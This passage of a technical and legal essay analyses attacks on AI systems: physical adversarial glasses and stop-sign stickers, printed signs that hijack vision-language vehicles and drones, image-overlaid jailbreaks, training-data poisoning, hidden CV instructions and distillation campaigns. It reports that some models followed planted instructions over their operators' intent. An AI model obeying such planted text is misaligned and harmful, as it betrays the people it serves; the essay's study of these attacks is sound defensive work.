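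The last two rows describe the same attack. An accomplice at the labelling firm spends a day in March attaching false names, and the door first opens to the thief in October. ETSI tells analysts to include the time needed to mount the attack successfully, which could mean the one day of work or the whole seven months. The two readings differ by 19 points, enough to turn a critical risk into a minor one. Waiting takes the accomplice almost no effort, so it seems wrong to count it as difficulty. ETSI warns analysts to take care with the time factor, but it is mainly concerned with attacks that take years to develop, such as those that require a quantum computer. In data poisoning, however, the attacker finishes the work long before the harm appears.

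### Does AI change the impact?

The 2022 ETSI report claims that if a system has the same purpose with and without AI, its failure has the same impact. This is hard to dispute for a single break-in, since stolen laptops cost the same to replace whether the thief copied a badge or altered a picture to fool an AI lock. The report allows for a greater impact if the business comes to depend on the AI, for example if the owner dismisses the night guard after installing the lock.

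Two systems with the same purpose can have different assets. A face-recognition lock that replaces a badge reader still lets employees in, but it also stores a photograph of each employee and a list of numbers describing their face. Somebody who copies these records causes a loss that wasn't possible with the badge reader, and employees can't replace their faces as they could a badge. Recovery can also take longer. The company can cancel a copied badge in minutes, but the vendor may need weeks to retrain a poisoned model, and the company has to guard the door in the meantime.

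Scale can also raise the impact, because the ETSI method adds 1 for a moderate number of repeated attacks and 2 for a heavy number, up to the maximum of 3. If a company uses the same poisoned model in all its offices and thieves exploit it in several of them, the impact rises from 2 to 3. Even with a likelihood of 1, this moves the risk from minor to major. A flaw in a popular type of badge could spread in the same way, so the increase depends more on how many buildings share a component than on whether the component is AI.

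In the method, impact is "mostly immutable" unless the system's design or purpose changes, which is a more careful claim than the 2022 report makes. Replacing a badge reader with a trained model changes the system's design, so the owner should score the impact again, even if the door still opens for the same people.

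## Attacks through the physical world

Altering a picture to fool the lock scored 24 points for difficulty, but that total rested on illustrative estimates. Experiments give a better idea of how hard such an attack is. The thief's main problem is that he can't edit the camera's pictures unless he also breaks into the computer behind reception, so he has to change something the camera will photograph.

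*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) defines a physical attack as one in which the attacker manipulates the physical state that a model analyses, rather than the digital record of it. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) makes the same distinction for attackers who can alter only the physical objects that appear in an image.

Such an attacker often alters an object, such as a road sign or a pair of glasses, but can also use light or sound. Sharif and colleagues describe glasses that spoil a camera's picture by shining invisible near-infrared light into it. They also cite researchers who made noises that people can't understand but speech-recognition systems recognize as commands.

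Other attackers target the sensor. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera, so that the attacker doesn't have to alter each object the camera photographs. Hardware faults count as physical attacks only if somebody causes them from outside, for example with an electrical pulse. Disturbing a memory chip by running software on the same computer is a digital attack.

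A digital attack can also have physical consequences. If somebody at home uploads a false staff photograph and the door opens to a stranger, the result is physical but the attack isn't. It helps to record separately where the manipulation enters the system and what effect it has:

| | Digital effect | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital entry** | A thief logs in to the vendor's storage and copies the model | Somebody uploads a false staff photograph, and the door opens to a stranger |
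| **Physical entry** | A visitor hands in a printed letter with hidden instructions; reception scans it, and the AI agent emails him the company's files | A stranger wears printed glasses, and the door opens |

An attack's entry point is where the system first receives the manipulation, even if the attacker prepared it elsewhere. Most physical attackers prepare theirs on a computer. The entry point helps identify who could stop the attack, and the effect helps identify who could get hurt. For example, a guard at the door might notice odd glasses but would never see an upload.

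*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews a report by Marcus Comiter that separates physical attacks from digital ones and visible attacks from invisible ones. Neither distinction is based on an attack's effect, so the stolen model and the uploaded photograph could fall into the same categories under both.

### From the glasses to the bolt

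A pattern on a pair of glasses meant to fool a face-recognition lock has to pass through several steps before the bolt moves, and each step can weaken it.

The first obstacle is printing. When Sharif and colleagues edited faces digitally, they fooled the model every time with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would obscure such a small change. A physical attacker therefore needs larger changes, in colours that a printer can reproduce.

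Distance, angle and light change constantly as a car moves. From far away a sign fills only a few pixels, and from the side its shape is distorted. The lock's camera is fixed, the lighting is steady and the thief can choose where to stand, so the lock seems easier to attack than a car.

The sensor may also fail to record the pattern. Many access-control systems photograph faces in near-infrared light, where printed colours can look different. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif designed attacks for near-infrared cameras to test a belief that these systems are more secure because their images vary less.

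Software finds the face or sign in the camera's picture, crops the picture and passes it to the model. A different crop shifts the attacker's pattern and can spoil the attack. Even if the model is fooled once, the system may compare several pictures before it acts. Suppose a thief wears patterned glasses that fool the model on 80% of pictures, and a face-recognition lock requires ten matches in a row. If the pictures were independent, he would succeed about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). His real chances are probably better, because the pictures all show the same glasses in the same light and so aren't independent.

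A second sensor helps if the attacker's object doesn't affect it in the same way. Another camera feeding the same model would add little, whereas a badge reader would force the thief to steal a badge too. Finally, the rest of the machine can also prevent harm. For example, a car with a separate emergency brake may still stop for a pedestrian after its sign-recognition system misreads a stop sign.

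### Printed glasses and altered stop signs

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames on glossy paper, for about $0.22 a pair, and stuck them to real frames. They knew the internals of the two face-recognition models they attacked, one of which recognised 10 people and the other 143. For each model, three of the researchers each tried to pass as a randomly chosen person. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, which they thought was realistic for access control.

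Four of the six impersonations worked in at least 87% of the pictures, and the other two in about 16%. When the researchers required a minimum level of confidence for a match, as the lock does, this stopped some of the attacks but not all. Two impersonations still worked every time, two fell to 75% and 48%, and the two weakest never worked.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, moved to the road, a less controlled setting. They wanted a model to classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They searched for one pattern that worked across many photographs taken at different distances and angles, and confined it to parts of the sign where it could pass for graffiti. They also penalised colours that printers reproduce badly.

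Researchers put black and white stickers on a real sign to make a model give a specific wrong answer. It did so at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. A second model misread a similarly altered sign at 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames checked from the car.

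These high rates came from favourable conditions. Eykholt and colleagues had built both models, had full access to them, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When the crops were partly random, the first model gave the intended wrong answer 70% of the time, down from 100%, and a wrong answer of any kind 90% of the time.

Cropping was part of a wider dispute over whether these attacks would work against a complete driving system. These models were classifiers, which name the sign in a picture that already shows little else. A car also needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack failed against standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. The exchange showed that physical attacks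 were possible, but that success against one part of a system was poor evidence of success against the whole.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested that second point on four recent car models from major brands. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the patterns on two publicly available AI models and hoped the patterns would also fool the cars.

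Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, three times each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks made for one model were used on another. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the original papers generally counted individual frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign.

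Both successful attacks were against the same car's stop sign recognition. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method, so the old attack still worked against a product on sale, although nobody could have predicted which product.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may explain many of the failures. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars remembered it for at least a minute, until they had passed its location. An attacker therefore has to hide a sign from such a car throughout its approach, but needs to make a false sign appear only once.

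The difference can be large. Suppose that the approach has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the attack works in each with probability *x*:

chance of hiding a sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and gets a false sign accepted about 97% of the time. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, so they exaggerate the gap if the same sticker in the same light tends to work on all of them or none.

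Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' models and the public ones may matter just as much.

Wang and colleagues also tested the cars only at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and did not try false signs on them. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is based on the sales of whole brands, so it assumes that one car model can represent all the others a brand sells. Still, 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that a risk assessment for a car shouldn't use a success rate from a laboratory model without adjustment.

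The lock is like a car facing a false sign, because one match is enough to open the door. If it takes five pictures and opens on any match, even the weakest glasses, which succeed in 16% of pictures, would work about 58% of the time, again assuming the pictures are independent. Requiring several matches or a stricter threshold would help the owner more than taking more pictures.

### Signs that give orders

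Recent research concerns robots and vehicles that use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Such a model can read a sign and follow it as an instruction, so an attacker can write a command in plain words instead of designing a pattern that confuses the model.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed one small robotic vehicle in front of another. The model controlling the second vehicle should have ordered it to stop, and the researchers used printed signs to try to make it order the vehicle forward. They took new photographs in varied light to test the signs:

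| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle in front | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

The first column shows how often each model ordered the vehicle forward without any attack. InternVL did so in about a sixth of cases, so the attack did not cause every wrong order given with a sign present. In one response, GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

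In a simulated emergency landing, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs until Burbano and colleagues put a sign on the dangerous one. The drone then chose the roof with the sign in 92% of runs. The wording of a sign generally mattered more than its appearance, which is consistent with an attack that works through meaning. But the attackers knew the developers' instructions to the models, and the models were older general-purpose ones in research systems. The results don't show how often a sign would work against a vehicle on the market today.

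Some experiments test only part of a physical attack. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) covers notices and labels that a robot might read, but its robot software couldn't read text from images, so the researchers added the words directly to the robot's list of observations. This tests whether the model obeys the words, but not whether the robot could read them through a camera from across a room.

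*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited street scenes. In one scene, the model had been told to drive ahead but followed a billboard's instruction to turn right. In another, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. Ignoring all signs would not be a good defence, because the model needs to obey road closure signs while disregarding instructions on billboards.

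Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring proof of a sign's origin would work only if everyone allowed to give the vehicle orders were known in advance. A smart speaker can be set to obey the members of one household, but the road workers who will hold up signs to a car can't all be identified beforehand. The office door is more like the smart speaker. Its model doesn't need to read text, so the owner can avoid this attack by not letting any model that reads text control the door.

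Researchers haven't settled on a name for these attacks. Burbano and colleagues call theirs "command hijacking", while *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) use "physical prompt injection". *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) uses the term "indirect environmental jailbreaks" for attacks in which the attacker never interacts directly with the robot. Someone who leaves a note for another person's robot is an outsider, not a user, so "prompt injection" seems a better term than "jailbreak".

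### One sticker, two professions

If a sticker on a stop sign causes a car to drive through a junction, a road-safety engineer and a security engineer will describe the sticker differently.

The safety engineer would probably turn to ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. In its terms, the car's inability to read the marked sign is a functional insufficiency and the sticker is a triggering condition. Mud or snow could be one too, and it doesn't matter whether anyone meant to cause the failure. The engineer wants to know how often cars will encounter these conditions and how much harm would follow.

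The security engineer would use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on cybersecurity in road vehicles. She would start from an asset, describe how somebody could compromise it, and rate how feasible each route is. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must also show that it manages cybersecurity risks before it can get a new vehicle type approved.

The two methods can give very different estimates for the same sticker. A safety team might photograph hundreds of signs with ordinary graffiti, find that the car reads nearly all of them, and reasonably conclude that dangerous graffiti is rare. But an attacker would search for the rare pattern that makes the car misread the sign.

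Both processes can also miss a sticker. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so the safety team may pass a sticker that was placed deliberately to the security team. ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 concern a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The sticker touches none of them, and the sign belongs to the highway authority, so the security team may pass it back. Neither team has to do this. A manufacturer can sensibly include the camera's input among the things its security team protects.

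The gap is harder to close when nobody knows who caused the failure. The billboard that made the model turn right could have been an ordinary advertisement. Burbano and colleagues also consider attackers who remove their message afterwards, which would leave investigators with no message to find and an undamaged vehicle. Unless the car saves its camera images, neither team will have much to examine.

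At least one catalogue of AI risks has the same split. The AI Vulnerability Database, as Krawczyk and colleagues describe it, lists adversarial examples under "security" and physical safety under "performance". An analyst could presumably give the stop sign both labels, but the labels wouldn't show that the security problem caused the safety problem.

### What the ontology would need

ETSI's text partly covers attacks through the physical world. A passer-by with a sticker would count as one of its "outsiders", since even "incidental access" is enough. ETSI notes that attackers can manipulate sensor input while an organisation collects training data. It also tells analysts to work out how a model's changed outputs would alter the system's behaviour, and how that would affect people and the physical world.

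The diagram has no place for most of these things because it contains no sensors, surroundings or moving parts. Every threat in it also needs an asset, and a thief's glasses would not normally count as an asset of the building's owner. An analyst can name the model as the asset instead, but the record then omits how the attack reached it.

Eight classes, joined in a chain, would fill the gap. For the lock they could look like this:

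| Class | In the lock | Relation to the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier (the object or signal that brings the manipulation) | Printed glasses | is present in |
| Scene (whatever the sensor can pick up, whoever owns it) | The space in front of the door | is sensed by |
| Sensor | The camera | produces |
| Reading | The picture | is input to |
| Model | The face-recognition model | informs |
| Decision | The order to unlock | operates |
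| Actuator (a part that acts on the physical world) | The electric bolt | brings about |
| Physical effect | The door opening to a stranger | |

A relation such as "places" would connect the existing threat agent class to the chain, so that the thief *places* the glasses. If low sun dazzles the camera and the lock misidentifies a stranger as an employee, the sunlight is the carrier and no threat agent places it. The rest of the chain stays the same, so safety and security engineers could share one description of the lock and disagree only about how the carrier got there.

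A digital attack would enter the process at a later stage. A false staff photograph affects the decision because the software compares the picture from the door with the wrong face, and this doesn't involve the carrier or the scene. An attack that takes over the bolt's controls would enter even later.

Two more relations would make the records more useful. "Works under" would link an attack to the distances, angles and lighting in which someone has shown it to work, so that readers wouldn't mistake an indoor result for an outdoor one. "Checks" would link a decision to any second sensor that has to agree with the first. The owner of several buildings could then find every lock that a single camera can open, and restore the badge readers on the most important doors.

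## Intent, permission and harm: borderline cases

Low sun and a thief's printed glasses can open the same door. Most people would call only the second an attack, but ETSI's definition, a threat agent enacting a threat, doesn't say whether the agent has to intend anything or whether an action that the owner allowed can count. A stricter definition would spell out four conditions. An event is an attack on an AI system if:

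1. a threat agent acts deliberately, aiming at a certain result;
2. the agent has no permission for that action, or none for that result;
3. the agent works by way of a weakness; and
4. the result would damage a protected property of an asset in the system, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The thief meets all four. The sun fails the first, and a technician who switches the lock off for repairs fails the second.

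### Attempts

The word "would" in the fourth condition means that failed attempts count. This agrees with the European Standard EN 304 223, in which ETSI calls an adversarial attack an "attempt", and it suits an owner who wants to hear about the man whose glasses nearly worked. But the standard isn't consistent, because it describes data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack in which malicious data "is introduced" into a training set. On a literal reading of that description, a labeller whose false names are caught by a checker before they reach the set has attempted an adversarial attack but hasn't poisoned anything.

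The third condition has to include weaknesses that the agent wrongly believes exist. Otherwise, trying a method that the system is immune to would not count as an attack, and the owner of a well-secured system would have no record of the people trying to get past its defenses.

Attempts are also hard to count. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out that the main US law against hacking punishes attempts as well as successes. They ask whether someone who defaces a stop sign has attempted to attack every car that passes, even those driven by humans, and whether someone who wears make-up all day to defeat face recognition attempts an attack in each place she visits. They leave both questions open. In incident statistics, it seems sensible to count one action as one attack and to record separately how many systems it reached. If 3,000 cars pass the sign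 in a day and each counts as an attack, that one action would dominate the year's total.

### Accidents, drift and intent

Suppose an employee comes back from holiday with new glasses, and a face-recognition lock mistakes her for the finance director. Unlike a thief trying to fool the lock, she didn't intend this result, so it is an incident rather than an attack. Microsoft's ontology could still record her because it includes benign actors.

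Data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a model receives, is usually not deliberate. A face-recognition lock, for example, makes more mistakes as the building gets new lamps and the staff grow older. But a spam filter can lose accuracy just as gradually because hundreds of spammers keep deliberately changing their wording to evade it. The filter's owner sees only the drop in accuracy, so calling it "drift" doesn't establish what caused it.

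Intent can also change while the input stays the same. If the employee finds that her new glasses open the director's office, and wears them again that evening to get in and read his papers, the second visit is an attack, although no one could tell the two visits apart from the camera's pictures.

Training data can be just as uninformative about intent. Calo and colleagues imagine a lender that invites internet users to rate behaviour as risky or cautious, to train a model that scores borrowers. A group of teenagers submits thousands of skateboarding pictures and rates them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and later defaults. Teenagers who sincerely thought skateboarding was safe could have sent the same ratings.

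The first condition requires a purpose but not malice. A student who, for fun, coaxes a chatbot into revealing its system prompt still intends that result. US courts have taken a similar view of ordinary computers. In a case that Calo and colleagues describe, Time Warner Cable sent signals to its customers' computers to slow down file sharing, and the court held that a transmission doesn't have to be malicious to break the law. The condition is harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a system without orders, because people disagree about whether a program can intend anything.

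### Testers and jailbreakers

A security tester whom the owner hires to fool the lock deliberately exploits a weakness and gets in, but she has permission. If her contract covers only opening the door and she also copies the staff photographs, the copying is an attack. The person who hires a tester may also lack the authority to permit some tests. A company that rents a chatbot from a developer can let a tester attack its own website, but it can't authorize tests on the developer's servers.

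Many researchers test commercial systems without permission, so the second condition makes them attackers even if they report what they find. This is acceptable if "attack" describes an action and doesn't judge the person. However, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that testing the security of any operational system may break US anti-hacking law, and that machine-learning research is probably no exception.

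A user who jailbreaks a model he pays for has permission to type whatever he likes, but the developer hasn't permitted the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of a model that reads text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture. They recorded the actor as an "adversarial user" and the weakness as insufficient safety training. This jailbreak meets all four conditions if a model loses integrity when it produces content its developer has restricted.

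In another test, the team told a language model that nobody would be hurt, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, producing a proof of concept for an automated telephone scam. A victim of such a scam could lose her savings, while the model's developer would suffer little damage. The definition captures only the smaller harm, to the developer, because the victim isn't an asset in the AI system and the fourth condition therefore excludes her.

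A criminal could also download a model whose parameters are public and train away its refusals on his own computer. If the licence allows such changes, he has attacked nobody's system, yet the scam victim loses the same savings. This is a good reason to distinguish misuse, which NIST added to its list of attackers' goals, from attack. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model and uses it for the scam commits both, while the criminal who modifies a downloaded model commits only misuse.

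Some people get past refusals for harmless reasons. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a poisoner's speech for a novelist, and she rewords her request until it writes one. The provider's terms might forbid users to work around refusals, in which case she acted without permission. But if the provider allows fiction, the refusal was a mistake, and the speech is what the developer meant the model to produce. She has damaged no protected property, so her action does not meet the fourth condition. A company that counts every reworded request as a jailbreak will count many harmless requests like hers.

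### Copying a model through paid access

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own products. In 2026 several American developers accused competitors of "distillation attacks", which are a harder case for the permission condition than jailbreaks are.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produces useful training data. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China and says the companies went through resellers.

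The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would hardly make one customer stand out. Anthropic's example of a prompt, a request for careful data analysis, looks harmless by itself. Anthropic says that tens of thousands of variations, sent from coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow ability, gave the campaigns away. Since no single exchange is recognisable as the attack, the event to record is the whole campaign.

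These are Anthropic's claims, and it has a commercial interest in them. The company says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies' support makes the claims more credible, though they probably relied partly on the developers' own data. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

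Another reply is that the accusers did something similar. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes that media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. The comparison exposes a bias in the fourth condition, which protects only assets in an AI system, though it doesn't show that anyone had permission to copy Claude. Under that condition, a competitor that trains on a developer's model can be attacking an AI system, but a developer that trains on a novelist's books without asking can't be, whatever harm it has done to her.

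The accusations cover a range of conduct that the term "distillation attack" tends to blur. Some companies allegedly opened accounts under false names. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A start-up could also pay for access under its own name, keep within the usage limits and train a rival model on the answers, in breach of the terms of service.

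The false accounts fit the definition best, because the companies used deception even to get access. The buyer of old conversations never touches the developer's system and may not have agreed to its terms, so it is hard to say what the buyer attacked. The start-up had permission for each query but not for the result. The second condition makes it an attacker, which seems too strong a label for what looks like a breach of contract. The weakness is also unusual because the owner can't remove it without spoiling the product, since useful answers always contain something that another model could learn from.

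If a breach of terms is enough, each company can decide what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) makes the related argument that H.R. 8283, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026, defines model extraction too broadly because it relies heavily on terms of service. A better second condition would require that the agent lack permission and also deceive the owner or get around a control. False accounts and jailbreaks would still count as attacks, while the honest start-up's breach would be left to contract law.

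Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?* that existing law gives too little protection against such a start-up. Copyright doesn't help the developer, because US courts require a human author and a machine wrote the answers. Trade secret law normally requires a secret, and the developer sells the answers to anyone. A contract binds only those who signed it. Anti-hacking law requires unauthorised access, and a customer with a valid subscription can get the answers without it.

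Tiwari's best precedent for a stricter rule is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a quote, but the court reasoned that the public had implicit permission to take only as many as a person could collect by hand, and that using a program to take far more could be improper. Tiwari wants Congress to extend this idea to large-scale copying through paid access, with exceptions for research, compatibility testing and benchmarking. She concedes that the case doesn't itself cover such copying, because a paying customer has express permission to send queries.

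Pending bills distinguish cases by the actor's nationality. H.R. 8283 and a Senate bill of August 2026 cover only foreign adversaries and foreign entities of concern, so neither would apply to an American company that copied a rival's model in the same way. A third bill, which CyberScoop reported in October, would have NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers of open models.

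An overly broad definition could hurt customers. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), developers can also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. One warning sign is round-the-clock use with no idle periods. A hospital that runs an automated service day and night might match that description, and would then receive worse answers without knowing why. From the hospital's point of view, its supplier would have secretly damaged the integrity of a system it relies on.

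### Whose interests count

The hospital's complaint is an example of a more general objection. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Albert, Penney and colleagues argue that security specialists take the system owner's side when they call everyone who interferes with a system an attacker. A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. The paper quotes a 2019 call from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for machine learning that nobody can deceive, and objects that the call never specifies who would do the deceiving.

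Their examples include several methods described earlier as threats. Someone might use membership inference to find out whether a face-recognition company trained on her photograph, and then use the answer in court. Extracting a lender's model may be one of the only ways to check whether the model uses race or gender. A project called EqualAIs alters photographs so that software is less likely to detect faces in them, which could help a photographer publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people in it.

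Artists alter their own pictures for a similar reason. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from researchers at the University of Chicago, change pictures in ways that people can hardly see. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to teach the model something false, so that altered pictures of dogs, for example, make it worse at drawing dogs. An artist who uses Nightshade wants to spoil the training, so she meets the first condition, and arguably the third and fourth. But she doesn't need permission to change her own picture, and the developer may have collected it without her consent.

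Glaze is easier to justify than Nightshade because it is meant only to keep a model from learning the artist's style, while Nightshade also damages what the model learned from other people's work. The distinction isn't complete, since a developer can avoid both by not using the artist's pictures. If the artist had sold the altered pictures to the developer as clean training data, she would have deceived it, and most people would readily call that an attack.

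Wearing clothing that defeats face recognition may also be an attack or not, depending on what the wearer is trying to get. A woman who walks down a public street in a patterned jumper only wants to avoid being identified, whereas the stranger who fools the lock on an office door uses the model's error to take something he has no right to. An engineer would call both evasion, since both make a model produce a wrong output.

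A job applicant who hides the sentence "approve this candidate" in white text also wants something from the system. The employer invited him to submit a CV, but not to instruct its software. He may feel that a machine shouldn't be judging him, but his trick mainly harms the other applicants, who are neither owners nor attackers. He would do nothing wrong by describing his real skills in words that the software is likely to look for. The third condition distinguishes the hidden sentence from that practice, because the sentence works only if the model fails to separate the text it reads from the instructions it should follow, which it can't do reliably.

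The same condition helps classify web pages written to influence AI search tools. A hotel can publish clear prices and answers to common questions, which help people as much as machines. If the hotel hides an instruction telling the tool to recommend it above every other hotel, it exploits a weakness in the model. Five hundred invented reviews are dishonest but harder to classify, because they could mislead a traveller in the same way as the search tool.

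Security specialists have a reply to Albert and colleagues. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes adversaries as making models violate "implicit or explicit security policies". On this view, an act is an attack only under a particular policy. The woman in the jumper attacks the camera under the city's policy, but saying so doesn't imply that the policy is fair. An artist could write her own policy, under which the developer's collecting program is the threat agent and Nightshade is a countermeasure, even though the altered picture is the same under either policy.

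This reply is right about what the word means, but it has two limits. First, an implicit policy is unwritten, so an owner can decide after an action that he had forbidden it. Second, a neutral definition can still have one-sided effects, because an engineer who receives a report of an "attack" will normally try to stop it from working again. Albert and colleagues imagine a government that responds to masks with software that can recognize masked faces, responds to patterned clothing with better-trained models, and finally gives up on faces and identifies protesters by their walk. The example is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that it may seem far-fetched. Their proposed remedy is mostly about conduct, such as vendors refusing to help customers harden systems against protesters. A record could help a little by naming the policy that the action broke and who wrote it.

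### Is deceiving a model hacking?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits, among other things, accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. It also prohibits intentionally causing damage without authorisation by knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command. The Act covers almost any computer with a connection to US commerce, but most cases also require proof of at least $5,000 of damage, an injury, a threat to public safety or one of a few similar harms.

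Calo and colleagues applied the Act to five invented cases, assuming that the technical methods would work outside a laboratory. They found reasonable arguments on both sides of each case.

| Case | Why it might be hacking | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| An abusive man hides a sound in a television advertisement that makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location | The sound transmits a command to her device, and she may come to harm | Voice control is an authorised way of operating the device |
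| The founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and a car crashes | The sign transmits false information to the car and endangers the public | A change to the street is hardly a transmission of code, and he bypassed no security |
| A shoplifter wears make-up that makes the cameras identify her as someone else | She sends the cameras false information, as the founder does | She may put what she likes on her own face |
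| Teenagers teach a lender's model that skateboarders are cautious | They planted a false association through a flaw in the design | They rated pictures as the lender had invited them to |
| An employee reconstructs patients' data from a model that recommends drug doses | The manufacturer never meant the model to give out the data | He was allowed to use the model and only queried it in a surprising way |

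All but the teenagers clearly meet the four conditions, at least under the owner's policy, and the teenagers meet them if they meant to distort the scores. The law is less certain because it depends on whether someone was allowed to use the computer or to damage it. The four conditions also cover a person who was allowed to use a system but obtained a result its owner had not permitted.

Earlier cases could support either side. A court treated a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch centre as a transmission under the Act, which might help a prosecutor in the stop-sign case. But when a gambler made a video poker machine declare him the winner by pressing its buttons in a certain order, another court declined to treat this as hacking because he had not bypassed any security. Calo and colleagues note that the poker decision is unpublished and so carries limited weight.

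They worry that a court might convict the founder and then have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't cover make-up. Physical danger doesn't neatly separate the cases, since a doctored sign may hurt nobody. The Act requires no proof of such harm when certain government computers are involved, so a traveller who wears make-up to keep airport cameras from recognising them might be at legal risk.

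The US Supreme Court has since narrowed part of the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, whatever his reason. Kumar and colleagues had predicted a narrow reading the year before and argued that it would improve security in the long run. The ruling should help the employee who queried the dosing model. The case didn't concern machine learning, and the Court did not decide whether a limit on access has to be technical or can come from a contract, which matters a great deal for distillation. It also didn't interpret the damage provision, under which a prosecutor would probably bring the stop-sign case.

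Whatever courts decide about hacking, the shoplifter has committed theft, and the founder may have broken laws on damaging road signs. The uncertainty matters more where no older offence fits, as with the dosing model. It also matters for researchers, because the Act has no exception for them, and Calo and colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to discourage their work. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose products are too easy to hack, but if deceiving a model isn't hacking, manufacturers may have less reason to prevent it. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Commission treat poor resistance to deception as a separate unfair practice, which would give manufacturers a duty to prevent such deception even if it isn't legally hacking.

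### Requiring intent or leaving it out

Suppose a company records 200 cases in a year in which a lock let in the wrong person. Investigators find that 6 were deliberate and 150 accidental, and can't decide about the other 44. The company had between 6 and 50 attacks if an attack requires intent, and 200 if it doesn't. The figure of 200 is a better measure of the quality of the locks than of burglary.

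Requiring intent makes reports late and incomplete. The guard on duty knows that a stranger came in, but she may need weeks to find out why, and until then she can't file a form that accepts only attacks. The requirement also discourages investigation, since a manager who never investigates will never have to report an attack. Leaving intent out lets the guard report at once, and the vendor can start looking for the fault. The drawback is that accidents and break-ins share a heading, so the security team may spend its time on harmless errors, such as the system failing to recognize employees with new glasses.

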